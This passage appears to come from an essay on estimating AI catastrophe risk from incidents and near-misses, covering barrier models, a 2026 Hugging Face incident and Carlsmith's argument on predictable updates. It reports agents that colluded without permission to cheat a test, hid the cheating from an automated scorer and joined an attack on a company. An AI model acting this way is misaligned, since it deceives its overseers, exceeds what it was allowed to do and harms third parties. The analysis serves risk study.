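They suggest revising the middle term, the combined failure probability of all the barriers, as an organisation accumulates incidents. This would be a simple form of near-miss updating. But they only illustrate the formula, using the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. They treat this loss as if it were the expected loss, assume a 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and infer that the failure had a 98% probability. A single loss is not enough to infer this, because the loss would have been the same if the firm had released software 100 times and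 failed once, which would make the probability about 1%.

*Belief at Risk* (2026) multiplies an agent's risk by the share of that risk its safeguards fail to remove, and suggests estimating that share from past incidents. This works only if the incident record also includes the harmful actions that the safeguards stopped.

Updating on incidents remains mostly a proposal. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that validation and updating are among the least developed parts of the field, and that near-misses that could stand in for catastrophes "are not well documented". Most of the models they discuss describe a single moment and assume that the parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is often good at others.

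They also argue that models can be useful even when their risk estimates differ, as long as they show the same safeguard helping most. For example, halving the failure probability of the people who review the agent's actions would halve both the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates. The two could agree on the relative benefit, though not on how much to pay for it.

### An incident "more than 50% of the way" to takeover

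In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that study AI risk, investigated and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents cooperated without permission to cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

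In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) judged that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra was comparing the severity of the two kinds of behaviour by their scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. The figure does not measure the probability that the incident would have continued to a takeover, so it cannot be used as a conditional accident probability of 0.5, the kind of score that the nuclear programme gives its precursors.

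The fraction of barriers an event gets past can be very different from its chance of going on to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a path to catastrophe has four barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time. An event that gets past two of them is halfway through, but it has only a 1% chance of getting past the other two. If the remaining barriers share a weakness with those that failed, the chance could be much higher.

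To calculate the probability, an analyst would need to know the state of the remaining barriers, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. Nearly all the data came from one week. Greenblatt notes that related activity had started in May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that week. The investigation therefore describes one serious precursor in detail, but it doesn't provide the number of similar events or the exposure.

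Which path the incident belongs to is also debatable. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they mostly tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer. That could be a reason to put the incident on a separate branch from a takeover. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. The case for treating the incident as a precursor to takeover depends on how readily agents that hide cheating from a scorer would also hide it from humans.

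A more systematic scale would make incidents easier to compare. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades them separately for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits) and deceptiveness. This keeps information that a single fraction loses, such as whether an agent exceeded its limits openly or secretly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an earlier METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

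*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies several factors into one score for how close a system is to loss of control, and tests that score in simulations. Its correlation with the outcomes was 0.57, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. A score like this could help investigators decide which incidents to examine first. To convert it into a probability, they would need to know how often real incidents with a given score progressed to the next stage. There may soon be enough incidents to estimate this for the early stages.

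### Predictable changes of mind

Serious incidents lead many people to raise their estimates of AI risk. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that they should often have done so earlier. Bayes' theorem implies that the average of an analyst's possible future estimates, each weighted by its probability, must equal the analyst's present estimate. If an analyst expects new evidence to raise the estimate on average, the present estimate is too low.

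This does not mean that the direction of the next change has to be unpredictable. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be alarmingly capable. The person would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% in that case and 10% otherwise, so the present estimate should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The estimate will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

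Carlsmith uses the same rule to show that the chance of an estimate ever growing x-fold should be no more than 1/x. The optimist, who thinks containment fails once in a million demands, should therefore see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever accepting the pessimist's estimate of one in 100. Carlsmith applies this test to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million, and asks whether such a sceptic can be that confident of never becoming more worried. Thorstad has since called that figure too high, and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.

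Carlsmith's own estimate was vulnerable to the same criticism. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. This implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems did arrive. Carlsmith realised that seeing such systems would be more worrying than an 8% risk implied, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

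Carlsmith suggests that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth. One reader objected that a boat's crew can grow steadily more confident over miles without a waterfall and then go over one. Carlsmith accepts that there are exceptions and gives similar ones, such as a long car journey that might be cancelled. The chance of a crash that day rises as departure approaches and then falls during the drive.

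Another reader cited economists' work suggesting that markets revise their interest rate forecasts in predictable directions, and argued that this can be reasonable when an underlying trend changes slowly. Analysts of AI incidents may likewise need years of data to separate a trend from chance. But a forecast that already includes the expected growth in use should not rise just because more agents produce more near-misses.

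The rule also has a practical limit because it assumes that the analyst has already considered every possible result, and real analysts have not. When an incident reveals a path that was missing from the tree, the old estimate may have been wrong. Carlsmith advises correcting it without trying to stay consistent with the past.

The rule provides a simple check for incidents that the analyst can foresee. Suppose an analyst puts the risk at 1%, sees a 20% chance of a severe incident next year, and would raise the estimate to 3% if one occurred. To be consistent, the analyst has to lower the estimate to 0.5% if the year passes without one. An analyst who would stay at 1% after a quiet year should already be at 1.4%.
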